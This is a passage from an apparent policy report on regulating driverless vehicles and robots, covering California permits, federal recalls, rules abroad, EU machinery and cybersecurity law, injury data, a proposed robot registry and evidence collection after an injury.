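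Until such figures exist, a buyer has to rely on tests. Many newer robots run on a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes in camera images and a plain-language instruction and produces movements. The model has no written list of forbidden actions for an assessor to read. It may handle a cup safely in a hundred kitchens and then pour hot water over someone's hand in the next, because hands rarely appeared in that position in its training data.

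A physical safety test should vary the scene more than the task. In some trials, the tester asks for something harmless, like clearing a table, and adds a hazard, such as a knife near a child-sized dummy, a pan handle sticking out over the edge, or a person who reaches in halfway through. In others, the instruction itself is dangerous. The tester scores how the robot moved, because a robot can refuse aloud and still carry out the action. The result should also include how many harmless tasks the robot finished, because otherwise a robot that hardly moves could pass.

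Every trial should run twice, once with the robot's force limits and other interlocks active and once on a dummy with as many of them off as the tester can safely allow. The first run measures how safe the product is, and the second shows how much of that safety depends on the interlocks. To show that fewer than 1 in 100 hazardous scenes end in harmful contact, the tester needs about 300 different hazardous scenes with no harmful contact. The tester has to repeat the trials for each new version of the model, because retraining it to fold laundry better can also change how the robot hands over a knife.

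### When to expand, hold or shrink a fleet

An overseer should set the criteria before seeing the results, so that the decision doesn't depend on a bad headline or a launch date. The thresholds below are starting points.

| Evidence | Expand | Hold | Shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rate of the current version | 95% upper limit is below the human benchmark | Estimate is below it, but the limit is not | Estimate is above it |
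| Dangerous rule violations | None in the agreed number of encounters | First event, with the cause under study | Repeat after a declared fix |
| Repairs | Passed varied tests, remote staff included | Installed but not yet tested long enough | Failed in service |
| New roads, weather or tasks | Evidence from those conditions | Evidence only from elsewhere | Serious events in those conditions |
| Remote support | Passed a stress test at the proposed size | Tested only at the current size | Failed at the current size |
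| Missing data | Auditor has miles or hours, and all events | Company promises them by a date | Company refuses them |

The worst row should determine whether a fleet is safe enough, but only for the conditions that row covers. If a fleet's cars are safer than the drivers who would replace them, grounding the whole fleet leads to injuries that the cars would have avoided. On Waymo's own figures, its cars avoid about three injury crashes per million miles, or 12 in an ordinary week of 4 million miles. Even if the true benefit is half that, stopping every car because of a freeway fault would probably hurt more people than it protected.

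By these criteria, California was right to remove Waymo from freeways and leave it on surface streets. School buses also belong in the last column, since the violations continued after a declared fix. The matching restriction would keep driverless cars away from bus stops when children board and get off, until Waymo can show an auditor that its cars have encountered enough loading buses without illegally passing one. After 3,000 such encounters, it could claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. At that limit, a fleet that encounters 1,000 loading buses a day could still illegally pass one every day, so the regulator should ask for far more than 3,000.

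## Getting and keeping permission to run driverless vehicles

A regulator can stop a fleet from growing, or shrink it, only if the law allows it. A government may require six things of a company that wants to run driverless vehicles: prove beforehand that they are safe, name who is responsible, ensure its remote staff are qualified, report problems, accept limits and stop when ordered. California requires all six. US federal law does not require advance proof that the driving software is safe. It relies mainly on recalls. China, Britain and Germany rely more on approval before launch.

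### California's three permits

Under California's rules of 28 April 2026, a company must get three permits in turn, first to test with a safety driver, then to test without one, and finally to deploy an ordinary service. The California DMV requires 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for cars and 500,000 for vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more. Truck companies can drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles at each stage in other states. Texas, Arizona and Michigan already allow freight trucks with nobody aboard, according to Trucking Dive.

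The 50,000-mile requirement excludes companies whose cars can barely drive, but meeting it is weak evidence of safety. Waymo's fleet now covers that distance in about two hours. At the human rate of about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet would average only 0.2 such crashes in 50,000 miles. A company with none could still have a true rate of 60 per million, about 16 times the human rate.

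The safety case is a better test. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which also supplies the definitions for deployment, requires the safety case to cover what triggers remote assistance and the average and maximum signal delay. The company must also describe how it tested its operations at those delays. Tesla gave Senator Markey no delay figure, but it would have to give one to the department to run driverless cars in California. The company can black out trade secrets in the public copy, which addresses much of the industry's objection to disclosure. However, the rules don't limit how long the delay can be.

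Much of the rest of the application consists of the company's own certifications. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company certifies under penalty of perjury, for example, that its cars meet industry standards for resisting false commands. The department may consult outside experts on the safety case but doesn't have to. It approves the application if it is satisfied that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

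The department has 30 business days to say whether an application is complete, and another 30 to list any deficiencies. If the department refuses a permit, the company has 60 days to request a hearing before the director or an officer of the department.

After deployment, a company needs new approval to add an area, road type or vehicle model, change its operating hours, drop a restriction or raise its top speed by more than 15 mph. It does not need new approval to change its driving software or enlarge its fleet, so it could go from 1,000 cars to 4,000 in the same city, all running new software, without amending its permit. These two changes are the most likely to turn a small fault into a common-cause failure. The department has more control during driverless testing, when a company must apply to add vehicles.

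California could require a stress test before each large increase in fleet size, and advance notice of updates that change how cars drive or request help. Requiring state approval for every update would be a mistake, because it would delay urgent repairs.

### Who may help or drive from a distance

The same rules separate remote assistants from remote drivers:

| Requirement | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
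|---|---|---|
| State permit | No | Yes |
| Driving licence | Valid | Valid for the past three years, and for that type of vehicle |
| Driving record | No set standard | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years |
| Training | Certified for each type of request | Certified for each type of driving task |
| Limit on hours | None | Heavy trucks only |

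California's original proposal required permits for both remote drivers and remote assistants, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The final version requires them only for remote drivers, which gives companies a reason to classify their staff as assistants. Waymo has a tool that lets its agents prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph. If using it counts as remote driving, the agents who use it need permits.

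The department confirmed for the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) that assistants may hold a foreign driving licence, so Waymo's agents in the Philippines can do this work. Companies must also describe how they decide how many assistants to have available, but the rules set no minimum.

A California bill, SB 1246, would add duties for remote assistants and for technicians who attend incidents in person, with civil penalties for violations (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1246 (Cortese)*, 2026). The bill was in committee in April 2026.

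### Police notices and emergency zones

In September 2025, police in San Bruno watched a driverless car make an illegal U-turn and could not write a ticket because it had no driver. Since 1 July 2026, an officer can issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to the company. The company must forward it to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. (The Assembly's overview gives 1 January as the starting date, but the regulation says July.)

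These notices carry no set penalty, although some news reports called them tickets. The California State Assembly found it unclear what the department would do with them. Koopman told Rodriguez (2026), in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company and that what happens after the citation is what matters. The notices could be very useful if a certain number of similar violations triggered an investigation, but the rules set no such number.

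The department may also miss some notices. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car or gives it to the company's representative, and the department relies on the company to forward it. Officers must send the department a copy only if they issue the notice without stopping the car. Regularly comparing the department's records with police records would reveal missing notices.

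When emergency officials mark out an area to avoid, a company has two minutes to direct its fleet away from it. The deadline is for sending the instruction, not for the cars to leave, so a car stuck at a dark junction could still block a fire engine after the company has complied. A city should set up the messaging before a disaster, because a company has 30 business days to provide the necessary information after an official asks for it.

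Companies must answer emergency calls within 30 seconds, using staff who know the car's situation and can stop or move it. This rule addresses the long hold times during the San Francisco blackout, but it doesn't limit how long the car then takes to move. An overseer should measure both how quickly the company answers and how long the car takes to move.

### Reports that may miss a traffic jam

A company with a deployment permit must now report its autonomous miles every quarter. The department will be able to use these figures and the company's crash reports to calculate crash rates for every permitted fleet in California, including those of companies that don't publish their mileage. The rules don't cover Level 2 cars. To decide whether a car belongs at that level, the department may use demonstrations, reports from other agencies, and the news media, as well as the maker's description.

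Companies must also report *immobilisations*, which the Assembly's overview defines as stops in an active lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. Most of Waymo's long stops in the San Francisco blackout would not count, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. The department may read the definition more broadly, since the report has an entry for cars that a remote assistant moved by command. The department should clarify the definition before the next blackout, or a company could report a few dozen immobilisations on a night when its cars blocked streets across the city.

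None of the routine reports covers how often cars need remote assistance. But the department may request any information it needs to judge the safety of an application, so it can ask for that rate, which all seven companies withheld from Senator Markey.

### Restricting or suspending a permit

Under the 2018 rules, California's Department of Motor Vehicles could only suspend or revoke a permit. In August 2023, cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, blocked emergency responders and stalled at junctions. The department could not order a smaller fleet, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. That October, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The department withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company, when showing its video of the crash, had paused it before the dragging.

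The department can now cut the number of cars, restrict where, when and in what weather they drive, or require a person aboard. It can do so immediately if there is an *imminent hazard*, which means a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation can finish. It cited such a hazard in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

Suspending a deployment permit ordinarily requires 30 days' notice. Grounds for immediate action include an imminent hazard, an open federal recall of the driving system, misrepresented safety information, and "autonomous vehicle functions that were not disclosed" in the application. The last ground clearly covers a hidden self-driving feature. A company might argue that a hidden remote driving tool is not an autonomous function, but omitting it could still make the application misleading, which is another ground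 for suspension.

A company has five days to request a hearing on an immediate order, and the department must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force meanwhile. To have it lifted, the company must submit data on how it has addressed the deficiency, but the rules set no threshold for how much data is enough. The department should announce a pass mark for each restriction, such as the number of varied lane closures the cars must handle without entering a closed lane, so that the company can plan its tests and the public can judge the decision.

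### A separate permission to carry paying passengers

The new rules do not change the California Public Utilities Commission's requirements, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out. A robotaxi company needs the commission's permission to charge fares and must submit a *passenger safety plan*. The plan explains how passengers will find the right car, get in and out, and reach a person during the ride. It also covers hostile people inside or outside the car, complaints, and access for disabled passengers. Companies that offer shared rides must explain how they will prevent and respond to assault.

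Waymo needed both permissions for its latest expansion. The DMV approved the new areas and vehicle on 21 November 2025. Waymo submitted its revised plan in January 2026. In May, the commission's staff asked for more detail on children travelling alone and on major disruptions. They approved the plan on 14 August, nearly nine months after the DMV's decision.

Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission could check only whether the passenger plan met the commission's existing requirements. The commission referred questions of road safety to the DMV and questions of local control to a separate rulemaking. Local authorities receive written notice of where and when a fleet will run, but they can't veto it. A transit agency worried about blocked trolleys should take its evidence to the DMV early, because the DMV has already approved the area by the time the passenger plan is open for comment.

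### Federal recalls and unfinished bills

NHTSA doesn't approve driving software before a company puts it on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mainly cover crash protection and equipment such as brakes and lights. A company has to apply to NHTSA for an exemption only if its vehicle can't meet a standard, for example because it has no steering wheel or pedals. If NHTSA later finds a safety defect, it can ask the company for a recall, and order one if the company refuses.

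A software recall is often an update that the cars have already installed, as in Waymo's school bus recall. The recall filing still puts the company's account of the defect on record and lets the regulator examine whether the repair worked.

No federal standard covered remote assistance as of March 2026. Senator Markey asked federal safety officials to investigate the practice and accused companies of "a stunning lack of transparency", according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). His office also promised a bill on where remote staff may work, how much delay is acceptable, what qualifications they need and what companies must report. He had not introduced the bill when he published his findings.

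That bill is separate from the AV Safety Data Act, which Senator Markey's office (2026) announced on 29 January. The act would require NHTSA to collect data on mileage, unplanned stops and injuries from every company. Outsiders could then compare Zoox or Tesla with Waymo, but the act would not set standards for remote staff. Representative Kevin Mullin had already introduced it in the House in July 2025.

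A broader federal law has been hard to pass. The House approved a general automated-vehicle bill in 2017, but it failed in the Senate. In July 2026, the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Such rules, if finalized, would be a major change because they would govern the driving itself. But a proposal doesn't give a company permission to operate, and the company still has to meet each state's rules.

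### China after the Wuhan outage

China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits after Baidu's cars stalled in Wuhan. The pause gave officials time to investigate, but it did not freeze existing fleets, and other companies continued to expand theirs. China resumed issuing permits in July 2026, before the public had learned the cause of the outage.

In August, China's industry ministry announced the country's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) reports that companies must manage risk from design through operation and complete simulations, closed-course tests and road trials before deployment. At Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, the car must monitor whether that person can do so.

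Autonomous vehicles in China must be as safe as human drivers, according to RTHK's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). This is hard to prove before launch, because no newcomer has driven the hundreds of millions of miles needed to compare death rates. Approval will therefore have to depend on tests and less serious incidents, so the choice of test scenarios will largely determine how strict the standard is.

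### Named operators in Britain and Germany

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver. An *authorised self-driving entity* is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a *licensed operator* must detect and respond to problems during the journey. One company may fill both roles. Under these rules, the licensed operator would have been responsible for helping the passengers stranded in the Wuhan outage, even if a software fault had caused it.

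British regulators can order changes, impose fines and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Withholding safety information can be a crime. Taxi-like services also need the consent of the local licensing authority, which gives British cities a power that cities in California lack. Most of this system is not yet in place. In June 2025, the government announced small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and full implementation in the second half of 2027.

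Germany has had a law for driverless vehicles since July 2021. The federal motor authority, the KBA, approves the vehicle, and an authority under state law approves the area where it will run. The vehicle's keeper must provide *technical supervision*, meaning a person who can remotely switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch constantly, because the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. A 2022 ordinance required supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, as well as a driving licence. An engineer may be better at diagnosing a failed sensor, but the degree is poor evidence that someone can judge a traffic situation, such as whether a school bus is loading.

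A German ordinance on remote driving took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. It treats the person controlling the vehicle remotely as the driver and allows remote driving only in approved areas. This avoids California's difficulty with job titles, at least when the person is steering. The difficulty remains for a supervisor who approves a proposed manoeuvre, which is close to what May Mobility's agents do.

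### Which model works best?

Advance approval makes most sense for faults that can affect every car at once, because a bad design may already be on thousands of vehicles by the time a recall begins. An independent examiner can also look for hazards that haven't yet hurt anyone. But the examiner sees only one version under selected conditions, and a fleet with permission can still stop together, as happened in Wuhan. Approval is also slow, and delay leads to more injuries if the cars are safer than human drivers. By Waymo's figures, its cars avoid about three injury crashes per million miles, so a one-year delay to a similar fleet that would drive 50 million miles in that time means about 150 more injury crashes.

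Supporters of self-certification can reply that no examiner can predict everything a car will encounter on the road. Self-certification lets companies launch sooner, learn from ordinary driving and send a repair to the whole fleet within days. But it exposes the public to faults before they are repaired, and sometimes again afterwards, as happened with Waymo's cars and school buses. Recalls also work better for defects in vehicles than for understaffed support centres.

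Graduated permits limit how many people a fault can affect while evidence is still limited, and they let a regulator withdraw permission for one type of road without ending the whole service. They depend on the right thresholds and honest reports. Cruise passed through California's earlier permits and won approval for round-the-clock commercial service only days before the disruptions it caused in August 2023. The new rules give the regulator the intermediate powers it lacked, but a company with permission to deploy can still multiply its fleet without another check.

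Graduated permits are the best basis for regulating a connected fleet, provided that increases in fleet size and major software changes count as steps that need approval. Recalls are still necessary for faults that testing misses. It would also be useful to require a licensed operator, as Britain's system does, because someone has to be responsible for the support centre as well as the car. China's standard and most of Britain's system, shown in the table, are not yet in force.

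| Task | California | US federal | China | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove safety beforehand | Test miles and a safety case | Self-certification to vehicle standards | Simulation, track and road tests; match human drivers | Match careful and competent drivers | Vehicle and area approval |
| Who checks | DMV; the utilities commission for paid rides | NHTSA, mostly afterwards | Government authorities | Government; local consent for taxi-like services | KBA and state-level authorities |
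| Name who is responsible | Permit holder | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Self-driving entity and licensed operator | Manufacturer, keeper and technical supervisor |
| Qualify remote staff | Licence and training; permit for remote drivers | No standard as of March 2026 | None among the announced duties | Through the operator's licence | Technical qualification; separate rules for remote driving |
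| Report | Miles, crashes, immobilisations and police notices | Crashes and defects | Safety management continues after launch | Safety information; withholding it can be a crime | Operating data to the KBA on request |
| Accept limits | Roads, areas, weather, hours and fleet size | Through recalls and exemptions | Stated operating limits | Conditions on authorisations and permits | Approved areas |
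| Stop when ordered | Immediate restriction or suspension | Recall | Local suspension; national permit pause | Suspension or withdrawal | Withdrawal of approval |
| If the authority refuses | No service; hearing on request | No advance approval to refuse | No deployment | No driverless service | No driverless operation on public roads |

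## Meeting the rules for home, delivery, factory and humanoid robots

In California, a robotaxi company needs a permit before its first driverless ride. The maker of a robot mower, a warehouse robot or a humanoid usually needs no operating permit in the United States or the European Union, whatever the size of its fleet. Four other kinds of law apply. Product law governs what companies may sell, workplace law governs how employers may use robots, and cybersecurity law governs how makers must protect robots from takeover. City and state street rules govern robots on the pavement.

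The table shows what a company must do if it sells a bladed yard robot like Yarbo's on both sides of the Atlantic.

| Stage | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Assess the risks, including foreseeable misuse; meet the machinery safety requirements; compile a technical file; sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. From 11 December 2027, do the same for cybersecurity and announce how long updates will last | Obtain federal authorisation for the radio, but not for the mower itself; normally follow a voluntary mower standard; obey state laws on passwords |
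| After a vulnerability report | Find out whether an attacker has used the flaw. If so, warn the authorities within 24 hours, send details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix, and tell affected users. From 11 December 2027, handle unexploited flaws too | Decide whether the flaw is a defect that could seriously hurt someone. If so, report it to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours |
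| After an injury | Report a serious accident without undue delay to the country where it happened; correct, withdraw or recall a mower that breaks the rules | Report within 24 hours if the evidence points to a dangerous defect, and arrange a recall. If a worker dies, the employer reports it within 8 hours; for a hospital admission, amputation or lost eye, within 24 |

In both places the maker usually assesses its own mower. But an EU authority can later demand the technical file, and the source code if it needs the code to check compliance. Unlike a buyer, the authority therefore has a way to find an undisclosed layer.

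### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The main safety law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Parliament and the member states amended it in July 2026 but did not change that date. EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace risks, confirmed this in August in its note *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

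The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU electrical or radio law covers them. The European Commission's guide to the old directive applied a similar exclusion to housekeeping machines such as vacuum cleaners, but not to gardening machines. On that reading, the regulation covers the mower but not a robot vacuum. A humanoid that washes dishes and also clears snow could be covered or excluded. Its maker should settle this early, because it determines whether the rules below apply.

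A mower that works by itself is *autonomous mobile machinery*. A remote supervisor may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see its movements and working area, directly or on a screen, while doing so. The law also requires the mower's own control system to perform every safety function whatever the supervisor orders, which is the principle behind an interlock.

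Someone who steers the mower from a distance is a driver, and different rules apply. A remote-controlled machine must stop by itself if the driver loses control, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no valid signal arrives within a specified time. The regulation sets no maximum for that time, so a buyer should ask for the figure.

The regulation also prevents an autonomous machine from operating when its supervisory function is inactive. That is sensible for one mower, but if the function depends on a shared server, a server failure could stop the whole fleet. Under a separate rule, a lost connection must not create a hazard. The maker of a delivery cart could satisfy both rules by having the cart finish crossing a road before it shuts down, though the text doesn't state this explicitly. The regulation doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise. It requires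 only that the supervisor have a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, which would be hard with 100 mowers at once.

An autonomous machine must either work inside a protected enclosure or detect people, animals and obstacles that it could endanger. A mower that drives onto a person, as Yarbo's did, would have trouble meeting that requirement in an open garden. The emergency-stop rule should be stricter. The stop must hold until someone specifically overrides it, but the regulation doesn't require that person to be at the machine.

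The regulation also requires adequate protection of safety-critical software and data from accidental or intentional corruption, and a control system that can withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" to make the machine dangerous. An attack using a password common to every mower would be hard to describe as unforeseeable. The machine must also record changes to its software. Logs of interventions and safety-software versions must cover five years after each upload, and records of an autonomous system's safety decisions must be kept for one year. But these logs exist only to prove compliance to an authority, so the regulation doesn't entitle an injured neighbour to see them.

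The regulation is weaker on updates. A change counts as a *substantial modification* only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, so an update planned from the start doesn't count, even if it reaches 10,000 mowers overnight. The manufacturer must still assess the risks of the changes it expects in a self-learning machine.

### Where the AI Act applies

Safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" need an outside examiner, but makers disagree about what the phrase covers. For example, a robot mower's camera system that stops the blade for a child may use a neural network that never changes after the mower leaves the factory. If "self-evolving" means learning during use, the maker can assess that system itself. If it also includes learning during development, most camera-based safety systems need an outside examiner. A maker who is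 unsure should get the examination, because a system that fails to recognise a child will fail on every mower that uses it.

Such a system could also have fallen under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed most of that overlap in July. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the European Commission must now write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation, and the new rules must apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, notes that this change was proposed at short notice and long remained contentious.

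One set of rules should be easier for a small maker to follow than two. The drawback is delay, because until 2028 the maker has to work with the Machinery Regulation's own, more limited provisions on AI. The transferred requirements include monitoring a system after sale and reporting serious incidents, which matter more for a robot that receives updates than for an ordinary machine.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

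The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers almost any product that connects to a network, including the vacuums that the Machinery Regulation leaves out. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms, and its design and support duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers file reports through one online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which describes it in *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

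The 24-hour clock for reporting a flaw starts only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, so a researcher's report is not enough by itself. By that test, Yarbo would not have had to report its shared passwords even if they had come to light this autumn, because only researchers are known to have used them. But makers must also report severe incidents, which include events "capable of" weakening the protection of important functions, so whether Yarbo would have had to report is arguable. Reporting voluntarily is safer, and under the act, filing a notice does not in itself increase the maker's liability.

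The reporting duties apply to robots already in people's gardens, including models the maker no longer supports. A maker that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty to repair flaws, however, generally doesn't cover products sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them later. The maker of a mower bought this Christmas may therefore have to report an attack but have no duty under this act to fix the cause.

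For later sales, the maker must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. It must also account for longer expected use, so five years would be hard to justify for a mower built to last ten. Buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends.

### Should the hacking rules wait?

The Machinery Regulation's hacking rules start almost 11 months before the Cyber Resilience Act's design rules. Four European trade associations, including the one for garden equipment makers, asked the Commission to delay the hacking rules until December 2027. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, they said compliance would cost more than €1 million for each platform (a design shared by several of a maker's products), and some companies would face an extra €5 million. They also complained that the technical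 standards would arrive very late. The associations' own text, CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), adds that smaller companies need time to hire or train experts.

European trade unions replied that the dangers of remote access are not new and that companies which have done nothing so far would not use the extra time. That criticism is unfair to a small manufacturer waiting for a standard that doesn't exist yet. But a company doesn't need a standard to give each mower its own password or to stop one customer's account from controlling another customer's machine. If the Commission ever grants a delay, it should delay only the paperwork and still require those two protections on time.

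### American product and workplace law

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission does not approve mowers before sale. Companies must report to it when they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect, even if no one has been hurt. They normally have up to ten working days to investigate before reporting. A flaw that lets a stranger start a mower's blade fits the law's description of a defect, although the law doesn't mention hacking. The company usually negotiates a recall with the commission, and for a connected robot the remedy could be a software update.

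The United States has no general federal counterpart to the Cyber Resilience Act. California has required "reasonable" security in connected devices since 2020. A device that allows logins from outside the home network can meet that standard by having a unique password or by making the owner set a new one before first use. Yarbo gave its robots a common root password and did not make owners set a new one before first use.

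Employers are responsible for robot safety at work. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots, so it relies on general rules about guarding machines and cutting their power before repairs, and on the employer's duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure someone. Once a security agency has published a flaw that lets strangers move a robot remotely, an employer that keeps using that robot around staff will find it hard to claim it did not recognise the hazard.

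### Delivery robots on the pavement

States and cities have the most direct control over delivery robots, and their rules differ widely. Pennsylvania's Act 106 of 2020 treats a delivery robot as a pedestrian and allows it to weigh up to 550 pounds without cargo and travel at up to 12 mph on the pavement. At that weight and speed, it would hit someone with about three times the energy of an 80-kilogram runner at the same speed, and it would be less able to swerve.

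In 2017, San Francisco required a permit to test delivery robots, allowed three per company and nine in the whole city, and required a person to stay close to each one. Such a cap limits how many robots a shared fault can affect, but no company could run a business with three robots. A city that wants to limit that risk and still let companies operate commercially could let a fleet grow in steps, as long as the company shows at each step that it can quickly clear stalled robots from kerb ramps and crossings, where they can block wheelchair users.

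### Proposals about humanoids and foreign robots

In Congress, the American Security Robotics Act would bar federal agencies from buying or using ground robots, including humanoids, from China and other countries the United States treats as adversaries. The Commerce Department opened a national-security investigation into imported robots in September 2025, which could lead to tariffs. A Massachusetts bill first filed in 2023 would ban mounting weapons on robots. None of these measures would involve testing whether a humanoid can safely perform physical tasks, such as handing someone a knife.

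There is some reason to worry about where a robot's data goes. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech research institute CIIRC, describes work by the security company Alias Robotics, which found that a Unitree G1 sent status data to remote servers every 300 seconds. The direct public evidence rests mainly on two 2025 studies, according to the same report. A government office with secrets to protect can reasonably refuse to use such a robot.

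Country of origin is a poor basis for a safety rule, though. The vacuum with the stolen-certificate flaw was a Shark, a brand owned by an American company. A purchasing rule requiring the two-account test for every robot would catch that flaw wherever the maker is based.

### What the two main standards leave out

Product law sets broad goals, and makers usually rely on technical standards to show they have met them. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and the installations around them. Its 2025 edition covers stopping, guarding, speed and force near people, and cybersecurity where it affects safety. ISO 13482 covers robots that help people directly. Its 2014 edition deals with robot servants, wearable robots that assist movement, and robots that carry people. A revision widens it to service robots in general.

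| Question | ISO 10218 | ISO 13482 (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover remote operators? | Partly: while someone controls the robot locally, nobody else can start it. It doesn't cover remote staffing | Partly: it covers the robot's controls, but not a support centre |
| Does it cover updates after sale? | Partly: a change calls for a new risk assessment, but there is no procedure for releasing updates to a fleet | Much the same |
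| Does it cover many robots failing together? | Only within one installation | No |

A certificate to either standard is therefore useful evidence about a single robot but weak evidence for a whole fleet. It may not even cover that robot. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, and the listed top speed of 1X's Neo is about 22 km/h. For humanoids in factories, the gap is different: the dedicated standard for robots that balance actively, ISO 25785-1, is unfinished.

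### What the injury record shows

The best American figures come from workplaces. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), Sanders, Şener and Chen searched the severe-injury reports that employers sent to OSHA from 2015 to 2022 and found 77 robot accidents. Stationary robots caused 54 accidents, which led to 66 injuries, including many finger amputations. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which led to 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. An earlier study by Larry Layne, a federal researcher, counted 41 robot-related deaths at work between 1992 and 2017.

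These numbers are small, at about ten severe accidents and fewer than two deaths a year, and they are incomplete. The severe-injury reports leave out states that run their own workplace safety agencies, and neither study gives a rate per hour of robot operation. Both studies' data end before humanoids began regular work, so they mainly cover accidents in which someone reached into a robot's cell or got in the way of a moving cart.

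Home injuries are harder to count. The Consumer Product Safety Commission estimates product injuries using a sample of about 100 of the country's roughly 5,000 hospital emergency departments. If robot mowers sent 30 people to hospital in a year and each had a 2% chance of arriving at one of those departments, the sample would have about a 55% chance of including none of them (0.98^30). Finding no robot mower injuries in the sample would therefore be very weak evidence that the mowers are safe.

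### A permit, a registry or neither?

The injury record doesn't justify requiring a permit for every off-road fleet. If a permit cost €1 million, the trade associations' estimate for the hacking rules, it would add €1,000 to the price of each mower for a company that sells 1,000 of them and €10 for one that sells 100,000. Small makers would leave the market, and buyers would depend on a few large fleets, each made up of robots with the same faults.

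The case for action rests on takeovers that researchers have demonstrated. One person could access about 11,000 Yarbo machines, and no authority had a list of them or a tested way to make the company disable them. Product law treats each mower as a separate machine, but the danger came from the connection between them.

A registry would address that at much lower cost. A maker would join once it had 1,000 connected robots with a blade, a strong arm or enough weight to crush someone. It would report how many were connected, how many hours they worked, who could send them commands, every known injury, and a telephone number that someone answers at night. Once a year it would show that it could cancel a stolen credential and stop the affected machines. If this took half of one employee's time, it would cost €30,000 a year, or €30 per robot for a fleet of 1,000 and less than €3 per robot for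 a fleet of 11,000.

The registry would also supply the operating hours that injury studies lack. If 11,000 mowers each worked 200 hours a year without a reported injury, the rule of three would put their injury rate below about 1.4 per million hours, assuming owners reported any injuries. After a few years, a regulator could compare makers and use the evidence to decide whether any type of robot needs a permit.

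Pavement fleets are the exception, and cities should require a permit for them now. Unlike someone who chooses to have a robot mower in the garden, pedestrians have no say in which robots they share the pavement with.

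## Reconstructing an injury and reporting it

Permits, recalls and registries depend on accurate accounts of what went wrong. When a robot hurts someone, the first account usually comes from the company that runs it, which also holds most of the evidence. An outside investigator may have only a few hours to secure that evidence and must do so before knowing which parts will matter.

### The first day

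Once the injured person has help, the investigator photographs the robot where it stopped, including its lights, controls and emergency stop, and then makes sure it can't move. Removing the battery is the surest way, but it may erase the robot's temporary memory. If the design allows it, the investigator should disable the motors and leave the computer running.

Deciding when to disconnect the robot from the network is harder. The company could use the connection to move the robot, update it or delete its data, but the robot may also be using it to upload the only copy of its video. If the company responds quickly, it should block all commands and updates to that robot and let the upload finish before the investigator disconnects the robot. If nobody responds, the investigator should disconnect it immediately.

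A robot can overwrite its video of an injury within hours. With 64 gigabytes of storage and four cameras each producing a megabyte per second, it starts to overwrite its oldest video after about 4.4 hours. If a mower injures someone at nine in the morning and keeps working, the video could be gone by early afternoon. A violent crash can also prevent an upload. In a letter to NHTSA, Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal point out that Tesla's automated reporting receives nothing when a crash disables the car's communications (Office of Senator Ed Markey, 2026).

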